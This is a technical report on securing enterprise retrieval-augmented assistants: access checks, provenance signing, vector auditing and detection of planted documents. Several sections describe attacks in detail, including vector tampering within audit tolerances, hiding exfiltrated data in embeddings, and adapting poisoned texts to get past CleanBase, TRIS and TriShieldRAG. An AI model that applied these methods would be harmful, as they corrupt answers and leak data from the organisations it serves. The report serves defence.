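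A live check runs after the search and before the model receives any text. The system queries the source, or an up-to-date permission service, to determine whether the employee can open each document at that moment. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on identity security, recommends such a check so that the final access decision isn't based on a stale index.

Checking hundreds of candidates for every question could be slow, and the source may limit how many requests it accepts. A company can make fewer live checks by filtering on the stored permissions during the search and then checking only the top 20 results against the source. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) shows how to apply permissions at both points, using a product from AuthZed, Maheshwar's employer.

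This combination catches rights that the source has withdrawn since the last update. It misses documents the employee has just gained access to, because the old permissions exclude them from the search, but that is usually less harmful than showing a document the employee may no longer see. If the source doesn't respond, the assistant should leave the document out and tell the employee that some results are unavailable.

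### The delay after someone loses access

Suppose an HR officer moves to the sales department at 9:00 on Monday. An administrator removes her from the HR group and revokes her individual access to a disciplinary file. The index refreshes group memberships every hour and copies file permissions at 2:00 each night.

| Method | Loses access through the HR group | Loses access to the disciplinary file |
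|---|---|---|
| Groups and named users on each chunk, copied nightly | Within an hour | After about 17 hours |
| Groups expanded into individual names, copied nightly | After about 17 hours | After about 17 hours |
| Updates triggered by each change | Usually within minutes | Usually within minutes |
| Live check | At her next question | At her next question |

The drive and the staff directory each trigger updates by sending a notification when a permission or group changes. The pipeline then updates the metadata on the affected chunks without parsing or embedding the text again. Notifications can get lost, for example while the pipeline is down, so the company still needs to compare the index's permissions with the source regularly. The pipeline should process withdrawn rights before new ones.

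Changing one folder's permissions could affect 20,000 chunks. If each chunk stores only the folder's identifier, and the answering service looks up the folder's permissions in a separate table, the pipeline needs to change just one entry. Files with their own permissions would need separate entries.

Combining the databases behind the index doesn't remove the delay in copying permissions from the source. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updates to a document's metadata and its embedding when the two were stored in separate tables. Their combined design removed that gap, but it would still show the disciplinary file for 17 hours if the connector copied permissions only at night.

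Retrieved text can also remain in a conversation. If the officer asked about the disciplinary case at 8:50, the retrieved passage may still be in the model's input at 9:10. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at each turn. The company should also check them before returning a cached answer, or an employee could receive an answer written for someone with more access.

The company can measure its own delay with a harmless test file that contains an invented word. An administrator gives a test account access to the file, waits until the assistant can find the word, then withdraws access and asks about the word every minute until the assistant can no longer find it. Repeating the test with access granted through a group or an inherited folder permission would show whether those changes take longer.

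### Answers that several people will read

In a group chat, checking only the asker's permissions isn't enough. If an HR manager asks the assistant about pay in a channel with 12 colleagues, all of them can read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the system must enforce the permissions of everyone involved in the interaction.

The assistant should therefore use only documents that every reader may open:

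allowed documents = documents(reader 1) ∩ … ∩ documents(reader n)

Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* recommends limiting the assistant to this overlap before it retrieves anything. In a large channel, the overlap may contain little more than company-wide pages, but the assistant could offer to answer the manager privately. If people who join a channel later can read its old messages, the system also has to account for them, perhaps by using only company-wide documents there.

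### Filters that infer permission from the text

The controls described so far follow fixed rules. Some systems instead use a language model to judge from the text whether someone in a given role should see it. This is appealing for old files with missing permissions, or for long documents in which only one paragraph is confidential.

*ARBITER* (2025) tested an AI-driven filter on invented roles and found it made the right decision 85% of the time. The filter's F1 score, which falls when it blocks permitted material or lets forbidden material through, was 0.89 out of 1. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same study. *ARBITER* acknowledges that the system isn't yet good enough to deploy.

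Giving the model confidential text and telling it what to withhold is even riskier. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on the GRADIENT dataset.

| Method | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Instructions on what each role may see | 46.52% |
| The same model also filters its answer | 33.81% |
| GPT-5.1 filters the answer | 10.42% |
| Model trained for this task | 6.28% |

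The stronger filter and the training helped a lot, but a permission system that leaked 6% of the time would be unacceptable for salary files. Filters that look for copied wording can still let protected facts through. Liu and colleagues tested one that removed any passage matching eight consecutive words or word fragments of a protected source. It stopped long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them to the answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

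*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions should remain deterministic and outside the language model, so that the same person and document always produce the same result. The evidence supports this for deciding which text the model receives. An inferred filter can be a useful extra check, provided it can only remove text and never grant access. It could hold back a passage that contains bank details and flag it for the document's owner to check the permissions.

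Fixed rules can't prevent every disclosure either. *Permit* (2026) notes that a model may combine or infer information in ways that simple document rules don't cover. If an employee is allowed to read a team's total pay and every salary except the manager's, the assistant can subtract to find the manager's. The employee could do this by hand, but the assistant makes the numbers easier to find. The rules permit each document on its own, so the company has to restrict the total or some of the other salaries as well.

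### Files that everyone could already open

An accurate copy of an ACL also reproduces its mistakes. Suppose an HR officer once shared a salary spreadsheet with "everyone in the company" to get it to a colleague quickly. For three years, nobody else opened it because nobody else knew where it was. After the company connects the drive to its AI assistant, a salesperson asks what the finance director earns, and the AI assistant finds the spreadsheet in seconds.

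Each permission check works correctly, because the drive itself would have let the sales assistant open the file. Pre-filtering, separate indexes and live checks can't help, since they all rely on the source's permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance says its own proposal also gives wrong answers when the underlying permissions are wrong.

The company should therefore look for widely shared files before it connects a drive. If the drive holds 200,000 files and 2% are open to everyone, there are 4,000 to examine. Software could search these for salaries, passport numbers, passwords and medical notes. If it flags 300 and an owner needs two minutes to check each one, the review takes ten hours. The software will miss some sensitive files, so the company might begin with folders meant for everyone, such as HR policies, and add others after their owners have reviewed them.

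If someone finds an exposed file after the launch, an administrator should immediately hide it from the assistant, then correct its permissions on the drive. If the permissions aren't corrected, anyone with the link can still open the file, and a later crawl or a new connector could make it searchable again.

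## Provenance records: proving where a chunk came from

Permission filters, trust levels and expiry dates depend on the metadata stored with each chunk. A provenance record is the part of this metadata that describes where a chunk came from, who wrote it, when the connector fetched it and how the pipeline processed it.

Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a developer's article on poisoned knowledge bases, lists information that an application may be unable to provide about its own text: who wrote it, who reviewed it, which version is valid, what the pipeline made from it, how to withdraw it, and whether the withdrawal has finished.

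### One chunk from wiki page to answer

The paragraph on carrying over five days of leave could have the following record.

| Field | Value for the leave chunk | What it helps somebody do |
|---|---|---|
| Source address and version | HR wiki, "Annual leave", version 14 | Find the exact page the connector read, even after later edits |
| Author | The HR officer who saved version 14 | Ask the right person about the claim |
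| Connector identity | The HR wiki connector's own account | Find everything else it brought in, if somebody steals its password |
| Fetch time | Monday, 9:15 | List the chunks that arrived during a break-in |
| Content hashes | One for the extracted page, one for the chunk | Detect later changes |
| Parser and splitter versions | Exact release and settings | Reproduce the chunk from the page |
| Embedding model version | Exact release and settings | Reproduce the embedding from the chunk |
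| Approver | A second HR employee, who approved version 14 at 9:10 | Find out who checked the text |

The HR officer saves version 14 at 9:02, and her colleague approves it at 9:10. At 9:15 the connector downloads the page with its version number and last editor. The parser extracts the text, the splitter cuts it into six chunks, and the third contains the sentence about leave. The ingestion program computes the hashes, gets an embedding for each chunk, and stores the text, embedding and record together.

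At 11:30 an employee asks how many days she can carry over. The search ranks the chunk first, the model answers "five days", and the assistant links to the wiki page. The answering service also saves the chunk's identifier and hash with the answer, so that an investigator can later find the text the model was given. The link isn't enough for this, because if HR publishes version 15 at noon, it will open that version instead.

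Some fields are less reliable than they look. The wiki records who last edited the page, who may only have corrected a comma. An email's sender address may be false. If the author is unknown, the field should be empty, because the connector's name would make an outsider's text look internal. The approver field has to include the version, or an approval of version 13 could appear to cover a change made in version 14. For a summary written by the assistant, the record should list every document the assistant read.

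The company also needs to be able to find every chunk made from a given source version, because withdrawing a text at the source doesn't remove the copies. In Eric's small test with one refund policy, all five queries still retrieved a false version after he withdrew it, and none did after he rebuilt the searchable copy.

Provenance records take up little space. An embedding of 3,072 numbers at four bytes each needs about 12 kilobytes, so a 500-byte record adds roughly 4%. Collecting accurate values is harder, especially for old files whose authors have left.

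### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash is very strong evidence that a text hasn't changed, because nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. But anyone can compute a hash, so an index administrator who changes "five days" to "fifteen days" in a chunk can also replace the stored hash with the hash of the new text.

A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone else a public key:

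signature = Sign(private key, record)

valid = Verify(public key, record, signature)

Changing the record invalidates its signature, and only someone with the private key can produce a new one. Because the record contains the chunk's hash, the signature also protects the text against undetected changes.

| What happens | Hash stored beside the text | Signature on the record, with the text's hash |
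|---|---|---|
| A disk fault changes one letter | Check fails | Check fails |
| An administrator changes the text and replaces the hash | Check passes | Check fails |
| A thief steals the private key and signs a false text | Check passes | Check passes |
| An administrator restores last year's signed chunk | Check passes | Check passes |
| The HR officer writes a false number on the wiki | Check passes | Check passes |

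A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key, so the company has to know who controls that key. When the ingestion program signs the record, the signature shows only that the program fetched this text from this address. An approver who signs with her own key vouches for the text itself. Neither signature proves that the text is correct in saying employees can carry over five days.

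The company needs a separate list of current versions to catch an old chunk that somebody has restored. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a system with this kind of check for document packages sent to devices that work offline. One editor can add text, but changes to existing text need several editors' signatures. Devices also check version numbers and a public log of releases. In the researchers' tests, the system rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update.

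Detecting false content was much harder. The researchers tested a small language model meant to flag edits that contradicted existing text. It did worse than guessing because it classified a near-copy with one changed fact, such as fifteen days of leave instead of five, as consistent with the original.

Provenance records also need the same read permissions as their chunks. A hash hides a long document well, but someone could recover a salary from its hash by hashing every plausible amount until one matched.

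### The gap between text and vector

The approver reads the chunk's text, but the search ranks the chunk by its embedding vector. A valid signature on both shows that the signer paired them, not that the vector represents the text.

Suppose the company keeps an archived page that correctly gives the 2019 leave allowance as fifteen days. A reviewer would have no reason to reject it. An insider who controls the ingestion program could give the page a vector closer to those of questions about current leave. The archived page would then rank above the current one, and the assistant might tell employees they can carry over fifteen days, even though nobody has changed the text of either page.

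An auditor can check a stored vector for tampering by embedding the text again and comparing the results. The two vectors won't match exactly even without tampering, because computers round numbers and different processors add them up in different orders. Many databases also compress vectors to save space. The auditor therefore has to accept vectors that are close enough, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes within that tolerance.

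### How much a tolerance gives away

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured this in angles. An auditor who accepts any vector with a cosine similarity of at least τ to the recomputed one allows it to be off by an angle of arccos τ. For a question q, the margin is the difference between two angles:

margin(q) = angle from q to the best wrong chunk − angle from q to the right chunk

If the margin is smaller than the allowed angle, an attacker can turn the wrong chunk's vector towards the question until it ranks first, and it will still pass the audit. For example, if a question is 30° from the current leave page and 35° from the archived one, the margin is 5°. With τ = 0.999, the attacker can move the archived page's vector by about 2.6°, to 32.4°, so it still ranks second. With τ = 0.99, the attacker can move it by about 8.1°, to 26.9°, so it ranks first.

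Margins tend to be small, with a median between 2.1° and 7.4° across five collections and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and MiniLM. The table shows the share of questions vulnerable to this attack in one of the collections, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Lowest accepted similarity | Allowed angle | Exposed with BGE-M3 | Exposed with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
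| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% |

These percentages are for an attacker who knows the exact question. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could attack 21.7% and 10.2% of questions at a similarity of 0.99. The percentages also cover only questions for which the right passage originally ranked first. Each question is a separate attack, so an attacker couldn't necessarily redirect them all at once.

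The auditor must allow larger angles when vectors are compressed. Half-precision storage uses 16 bits per number instead of 32. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 levels (8 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). Product quantisation cuts the vector into pieces and replaces each with the ID of the most similar entry in a shared codebook. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number. For each format, the researchers set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every genuine vector.

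| Storage format | Bits per number | Largest honest error | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

The ranges cover all five collections and both models. Much of the exposure at the smallest tolerances came from exact duplicates, where replacing one copy with another does no harm.

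The 100% figures describe the best possible attack on an angular tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a product-quantised FAISS index of 57,638 financial documents. For each of 60 questions, they altered the stored vector of one irrelevant document. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, but the chosen document ranked first for only 25% of the questions. They used a simple search for good codes, so a better attack might succeed more often.

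They also measured the effect on answers, using a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They planted an editorial note claiming that the collection didn't contain the requested information. With a tolerance wide enough for a low-precision version of the embedding model (about 25°), the note reached the top three chunks for 94% of 100 questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. With τ = 0.999, the note reached the top three for only 2% of questions and did almost no damage. Bringing an unrelated note into the results takes a much larger change than swapping two similar pages.

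### Recomputing the stored codes

The researchers solve this by comparing the compressed codes instead of the vectors. The auditor embeds the text, compresses the result the same way the database does, and checks whether the codes match. Compression usually removes small rounding differences. If a format rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.4321 and 0.4322 both become 0.4.

Values near a rounding boundary can still cause false alarms. One computer may get 0.4499999 and store 0.4, while another gets 0.4500001 and stores 0.5. The auditor therefore accepts the neighbouring code, but only where its own value lies very close to a boundary. It then replaces the stored code with its own, so an attacker gains nothing from choosing between the two codes.

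This method accepted every genuine vector tested on three kinds of computer and caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS attack. Requiring an exact match without the allowance for boundaries would have rejected about 9% of genuine BGE-M3 vectors stored in 8 bits.

The slowest step is embedding everything again. The 57,638 documents took 277 seconds with MiniLM on a laptop's processor, so 100,000 similar chunks would take about eight minutes. BGE-M3, a larger model, took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents, so 100,000 would take more than five hours. That is practical for a monthly job, or for checking new chunks before they become searchable. A company that rents its embedding model would have to pay for each run and need the provider to keep the same version available.

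The check works only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the embedding model, its settings and the codebook. The tests used English text and flat indexes, and the method doesn't verify the links between chunks in an HNSW index. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for securagen.ai, which funded the study and sells software in this area, though they have published their code and data.

The help-desk company can avoid part of the problem by never accepting embeddings from outside. If it buys a collection that comes with embeddings, it should throw those away and compute its own. It would then need the audit mainly to catch insiders and anyone who steals the ingestion password.

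### VectorSmuggle: hiding data in embeddings

Altered vectors can also carry information out of a company. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, considers an insider who can add documents to an index and read its backups. The company's security software scans outgoing documents for confidential material but doesn't examine embeddings. The insider hides data in the embeddings by changing their numbers slightly, and an accomplice who gets the backup extracts the data.

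Of the six methods Wanger tested, rotation is the hardest to detect. The insider takes two numbers from a vector, treats them as a point on graph paper, and turns the point around the origin. The size of the turn encodes the data. With b bits per turn and d numbers in the vector, the capacity is

capacity = ⌊d / 2⌋ × b bits

For 3,072 numbers and 10 bits per turn, this gives 1,536 × 10 = 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes.

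Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives 1,920 bytes per vector as the theoretical maximum. Using all of it destroys the vector's similarity to its text, so searches would stop finding the document. Wanger estimates that using about 290 bytes per vector would keep the search usable. At that rate, smuggling out one megabyte would take around 3,400 vectors.

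Even 290 hidden bytes may be enough to detect. Wanger trained a standard anomaly detector on clean embeddings and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives an altered vector a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. On 68 chunks of invented company documents, the AUC was about 0.6 for 64 hidden bytes, 0.86–0.92 for 256 and 1.00 for 512. On a medical collection of 16,763 chunks with shorter vectors, it was 0.83–0.92 for 64 bytes. Only very small rotations, which can carry much less data, went undetected for every model and collection, although Help Net Security writes this about rotation in general.

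An attacker who knew how the detector worked could change vectors without setting it off. Wanger didn't test whether vectors changed in this way could also carry hidden data. To read the turns, the accomplice also needs the original vectors, which are easiest to get if the attackers wrote the documents themselves. The help-desk index stores each chunk's text beside its vector, so an insider with a backup could read the text directly. Hiding data in vectors would mainly help an attacker smuggle out information from elsewhere or avoid the attention that a large export attracts. For most companies, this seems a smaller risk than a false ticket.

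### VectorPin and its limits

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, attaches a signed record to each embedding. The record contains hashes of the source text and the vector, the embedding model's name, the number format, the time and an identifier for the signing key. Before hashing, the software converts everything to a standard form, because the same word could otherwise produce two different hashes. An é, for instance, can be stored as one character or as an e followed by an accent.

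The check distinguishes between a changed vector, a changed text, an unexpected model and an unknown key. This helps staff respond, because a changed text may only mean that somebody edited the page, while a changed vector has few innocent explanations. Changing a vector after signing alters its hash, so the check would detect all the methods in VectorSmuggle that modify a vector. This follows from the design, and Wanger didn't measure how the check performs in a working company.

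VectorPin can't help if the attacker has the private key or controls the signing program. An attacker who controls the program can use it to sign an altered vector, as in the attack Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe. VectorPin also can't detect that someone has copied a text, its vector and its record to another entry unless the record includes the entry's identifier, which is optional. If the database compresses vectors and returns only approximations, they won't match the signed hash, so the company would have to keep the original vectors as well.

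| What happens | VectorPin | Recomputing the stored codes |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the database password alters a vector | Detects it | Detects it |
| An insider alters a vector before the program signs it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Somebody copies a text, vector and record to another entry | Misses it, unless the record includes the entry's identifier | Misses it |
| The HR officer writes a false number on the wiki | Misses it | Misses it |

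The two checks work well together, because recomputing a vector shows whether it matches its text, and a signature shows which key signed it. A company that can implement only one should probably start with signed records, which also protect the source address and the approver's name.

### What vendors offer

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four could return source citations with an answer, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the searched documents. The citations are the model's own attributions, and they would not reveal that someone had altered a chunk.

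Two of these vendors already sign other material. Anthropic signs the reasoning its models produce before an answer, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls in Gemini 3. When a customer's application sends this material back, the signatures let each company check that nobody has changed it. Retrieved documents had no equivalent protection.

Wanger found the same gap in vector databases. None of the seven he surveyed, including Pinecone, Qdrant, Chroma and FAISS, had a built-in way to verify stored vectors or their origin. Both surveys date from May 2026, so buyers should ask vendors what they have added since. A company can also build its own checks, because most vector databases can store a signed record as ordinary metadata, which the company can then verify before passing the chunk to the model.

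### What official guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Data and model poisoning is number 5 (LLM05:2026) and would include a false leave allowance on a wiki page. Vector and embedding weaknesses are number 9 (LLM09:2026) and would include an altered vector.

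The year matters when a policy or contract cites an OWASP LLM Top 10 number. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that vector and embedding weaknesses were number 8 in the 2025 edition and that their scope hasn't changed. Number 8 now covers the exposure of hidden instructions and other hidden context.

A vote by practitioners supplied 75% of the ranking's weight and 6,639 recorded incidents supplied the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The list covers all applications of language models, including many that don't search documents, so a company can't ignore the risk just because it ranks low. OWASP recommends regular audits of a knowledge base's integrity, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that OWASP doesn't explain how to tie a vector to its text.

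The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking hashes when storing or moving it, and using digital signatures to authenticate changes. A signed record for each chunk would be a reasonable way to follow this advice.

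MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the poisoning of retrieval indexes and a related attack called false RAG entry injection. In that attack, text inside a chunk imitates the start of a separate document, with its own title, author and date, and the model may treat it as a real document. The assistant's software should therefore take the source it displays from the signed record and never from the model's answer.

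A data bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets in a system, like the component lists that software companies provide. Two established formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe datasets. An SPDX entry can record how the data was collected and processed and whether it contains sensitive personal information. A bill of materials suits a bought or downloaded collection, because one entry can give the version and hash of the whole release. For a wiki that changes every 15 minutes, the help-desk company would still need a record for each chunk. A bill of materials also contains only what its publisher chose to declare.

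### What the law requires

None of this guidance is binding, though a customer could make it a condition of a contract. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

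Article 15's general duty to resist manipulation seems to cover a document planted to change a system's answers. But the article doesn't mention retrieval indexes, hashes or provenance records, and the provider can choose how to meet the duty. Article 10, which covers data governance, requires providers to consider how they collected data and where it came from, but it concerns data for training, validating and testing models.

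An assistant that only answers questions about leave and passwords probably isn't high-risk. That could change if the company used it to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, because the Act lists those uses.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies that hold personal data in an index already have duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the integrity of the systems that process the data, but it doesn't specifically require signed records.

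## Auditing the index, and finding and removing planted documents

An employee with a valid account can open a ticket that gives a false phone number for reporting stolen laptops. The ticket breaks no write rule, and its signature and provenance record are genuine. The company therefore has to search the index for planted text, preferably before anyone acts on it.

### An audit of the help-desk index

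The auditor begins by listing every source and everyone who can write to it, including the assistant if it saves summaries. She should take the list from connector settings, group memberships and database accounts, not from people's memories.

She then reconciles the index with the sources. For each source, software fetches the current items, extracts their text with the parser version listed in the provenance record, hashes the text, and compares the hashes with those in the index.

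| Result | Pages | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both places, same hash | 591 | The copy is accurate | None |
| In both places, different hash | 6 | HR edited the page after the last crawl | Somebody changed the index |
| On the wiki only | 3 | The connector failed | Somebody deleted the entries |
| In the index only | 10 | HR deleted the page after the last full crawl | Somebody wrote to the index directly |

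A full crawl should clear up the innocent differences, so the auditor runs one and compares again. Some delay is normal. In the *ConfusedPilot* tests, Copilot kept using files for up to a few minutes after they were deleted. The auditor should investigate any entry that remains after a full crawl or that names a page that never existed.

Reconciliation won't find the false ticket, because the ticket queue and the index hold the same text. Somebody has to read new and changed entries, because a random sample of the whole index would almost certainly miss the planted ones. If five of a million chunks are planted, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. If all five are among the 2,000 chunks that arrived this week from tickets, mail and outside websites, a random sample of 1,000 from that group has a 97% chance of including at least one.

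Within the group, the auditor can start with text that contains phone numbers, links, bank details or instructions to install something. She should also check early for text that claims to correct or replace another document, since the strongest single-document attacks used invented corrections.

### Test questions and the answer log

After each update, software should ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers. The help-desk company might begin with 60 questions where a wrong answer would do real damage, such as whom to call about a stolen laptop or how to change bank details for salary payments. Each question needs several wordings, because a planted text may rank highly for only some of them.

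The software saves the answer and the five chunks that the search retrieved. The chunks can show a problem before the answer changes.

| Update | First-ranked chunk | New in the top five | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | IT page on stolen laptops | Nothing | True number |
| Tuesday | IT page on stolen laptops | Ticket 4471 | True number |
| Wednesday | Ticket 4471 | Ticket 4502 | False number |

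A reviewer who gets an alert on Tuesday can remove the ticket before it affects an answer. If the company changes its language model on the same day as the index, it should also run the questions on the old index so that it can tell which change caused a new answer.

Sixty questions cover only a small part of what people ask, so a text planted for a different question may never appear in the results. The company can add a weekly sample of questions that employees asked. It should also keep the fixed set private, since an insider who knows those questions can plant text for others.

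The last part of the audit checks that the answering service logs the time, the question, the answer, and the identifier and hash of every chunk the model received, including any that the answer doesn't cite. At 300 bytes per answer, 10,000 questions a day would add about 3 megabytes to the log each day. The log needs its own read permissions because questions about illness or dismissal reveal a lot about the people who ask them. The company also has to keep old versions of the chunks for as long as it keeps the log, because nobody can recover a deleted chunk from its hash.

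### Scanning the stored corpus

Automatic detectors can help choose which entries to read. Some scan the whole corpus before anybody asks a question. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of unusually similar texts, which are typical of attacks that plant several texts for one question.

CleanBase computes an embedding for every document and links each document to the ten most similar ones. It then takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores, and sets a threshold:

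τ = μ + 2.5σ

If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 0.80. CleanBase keeps only the links above that threshold, then flags any group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another. Three false tickets about stolen laptops with pairwise similarities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 would form such a group.

Across six public collections, CleanBase wrongly flagged about 2% of legitimate documents and missed 6% of those planted by the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. Meta's PromptGuard classifier wrongly flagged 28% and missed 36%. DataSentinel rarely flagged legitimate documents but missed 98% of the planted ones. PromptGuard and DataSentinel look for injected instructions, which a PoisonedRAG document doesn't need. CleanBase took about a minute to scan 57,638 financial documents.

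An attacker who plants only one or two texts for a question escapes CleanBase completely, because it needs a group of three. Jin and colleagues argue that planting so few texts weakens the attack. In their finance collection, cutting the planted texts from five to two reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%. However, *ToxicRAG* did far better than that with one text per question, so an attacker with a better text may lose very little effectiveness by planting fewer.

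A company's own documents could also cause more false alarms than these collections did. Three yearly versions of the leave policy, or 40 tickets written from one template, are legitimate groups of near-copies. Jin and colleagues remove flagged documents automatically and report little harm, because other documents usually contain the same facts. They also wrote questions about documents that the detectors in their study had wrongly flagged. With CleanBase, the search found the right document for 85% of these questions, compared with 94% before. An attacker might also exploit automatic removal by planting two near-copies of a genuine page, so that CleanBase flags and removes all three. The help-desk company should send flagged groups to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically.

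### Filtering the retrieved chunks

Other detectors run at query time and examine only the chunks that the search returns. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 50 passages and applies up to three checks before any of them reach the model.

The first check computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second compares the question with the first 20 words or word fragments of each passage, using Jaccard similarity:

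J = number of words in both / number of words in either

If the question has eight different words and the start of a passage contains those eight and one other, J is 8/9, or 0.89. TRIS discards passages that score above 0.8, and applies a similar rule to pairs and triplets of words. This catches the copied question at the start of a PoisonedRAG text. In the third check, a language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage separately. TRIS discards a passage that strongly contradicts the remembered answer, unless the passage shows evidence of a legitimate update.

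TriShieldRAG, the defence by Mohanty and colleagues, has checks at more stages of the pipeline. It screens documents at ingestion, ranks retrieved documents partly by how trusted their source is, and then compares the answers that three models from different vendors give to the question.

The table shows attack success rates against these defences on Natural Questions. An adapted attack is one designed to get past the defence in that row.

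| Defence and adapted attack | Published attack, no defence | Published attack, defended | Adapted attack, no defence | Adapted attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase, attacker rewords the texts | 88% | 12% | 87% | 52% |
| CleanBase, attacker knows the system and all settings | 91% | 73% | 60% | 57% |
| TRIS, first two checks, attacker rewords the copied question | 67% | 3% | 45% | 32% |
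| TRIS, all three checks, same attacker | 67% | 9% | 45% | 15% |
| TriShieldRAG, attacker drops the copied question and adds a title | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |

The studies used different models and ways of judging answers, so the rows don't show which defence is best. But every defence did much worse once the attacker adapted to it, except CleanBase against the fully informed version of PoisonedRAG, which it had hardly stopped even before the attacker adapted. In the TRIS tests, rewording the copied question barely affected retrieval of the planted texts, and an average of 4.97 of the five still reached the top 50.

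TriShieldRAG shows why adding layers may not help. Its three models all read the same retrieved passages, so false passages can mislead all of them. In one test, the models' agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later checks to work as long as planted text made up less than half of the retrieved passages, but on one collection the limit was about 21%. When a system passes five chunks to the model, a single planted chunk makes up 20% of them, just under that limit.

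RobustRAG, an earlier defence, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so the passages never share an input. Munir and colleagues found that a well-tuned version did about as well as TRIS on Natural Questions but needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

TRIS would also have trouble with the help-desk assistant's questions. Its third check relies on what the model learned in training, and no public model has learned how many days of leave this company allows. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time. That avoided wrong removals but left only the other two checks to detect planted documents. The exception for legitimate updates may let in the kind of invented correction that *ToxicRAG* uses, though Munir and colleagues did not test this.

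When TRIS retrieved only five passages, the clusters were too small to be reliable, and the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time. The company would have to fetch at least ten passages, filter them and pass on the best of those left. With the third check always on, each question took another 16 to 19 seconds. Munir and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who know which embedding model the first check uses.

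### Tracing a bad answer to its cause

Tracing looks for the text that produced, or is about to produce, a particular answer. TRACE, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measures how strongly each word in a retrieved document pushes the model towards answering. The influence of a word with embedding x is

influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | document)‖

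Here P is the probability that the model's next words are y, the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and ∇ₓ stands for how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes when x changes slightly. A large value means the word strongly affects the probability.

In its balanced setting, TRACE takes the five most influential words or word fragments from each of five retrieved documents, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in at least four documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as y and takes the three most influential from each document. It raises an alarm if any of these appears in at least three documents. In the help-desk example, five planted tickets would probably trigger an alarm on the false telephone number.

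Averaged over three models and three datasets, this setting detected 88% of attacked questions and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer for 81% of attacked questions, which gives an investigator something to search for in the rest of the index. But honest documents can also agree with each other, and on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. A company that prints its help-desk number at the bottom of every page could easily get false alarms for the same reason.

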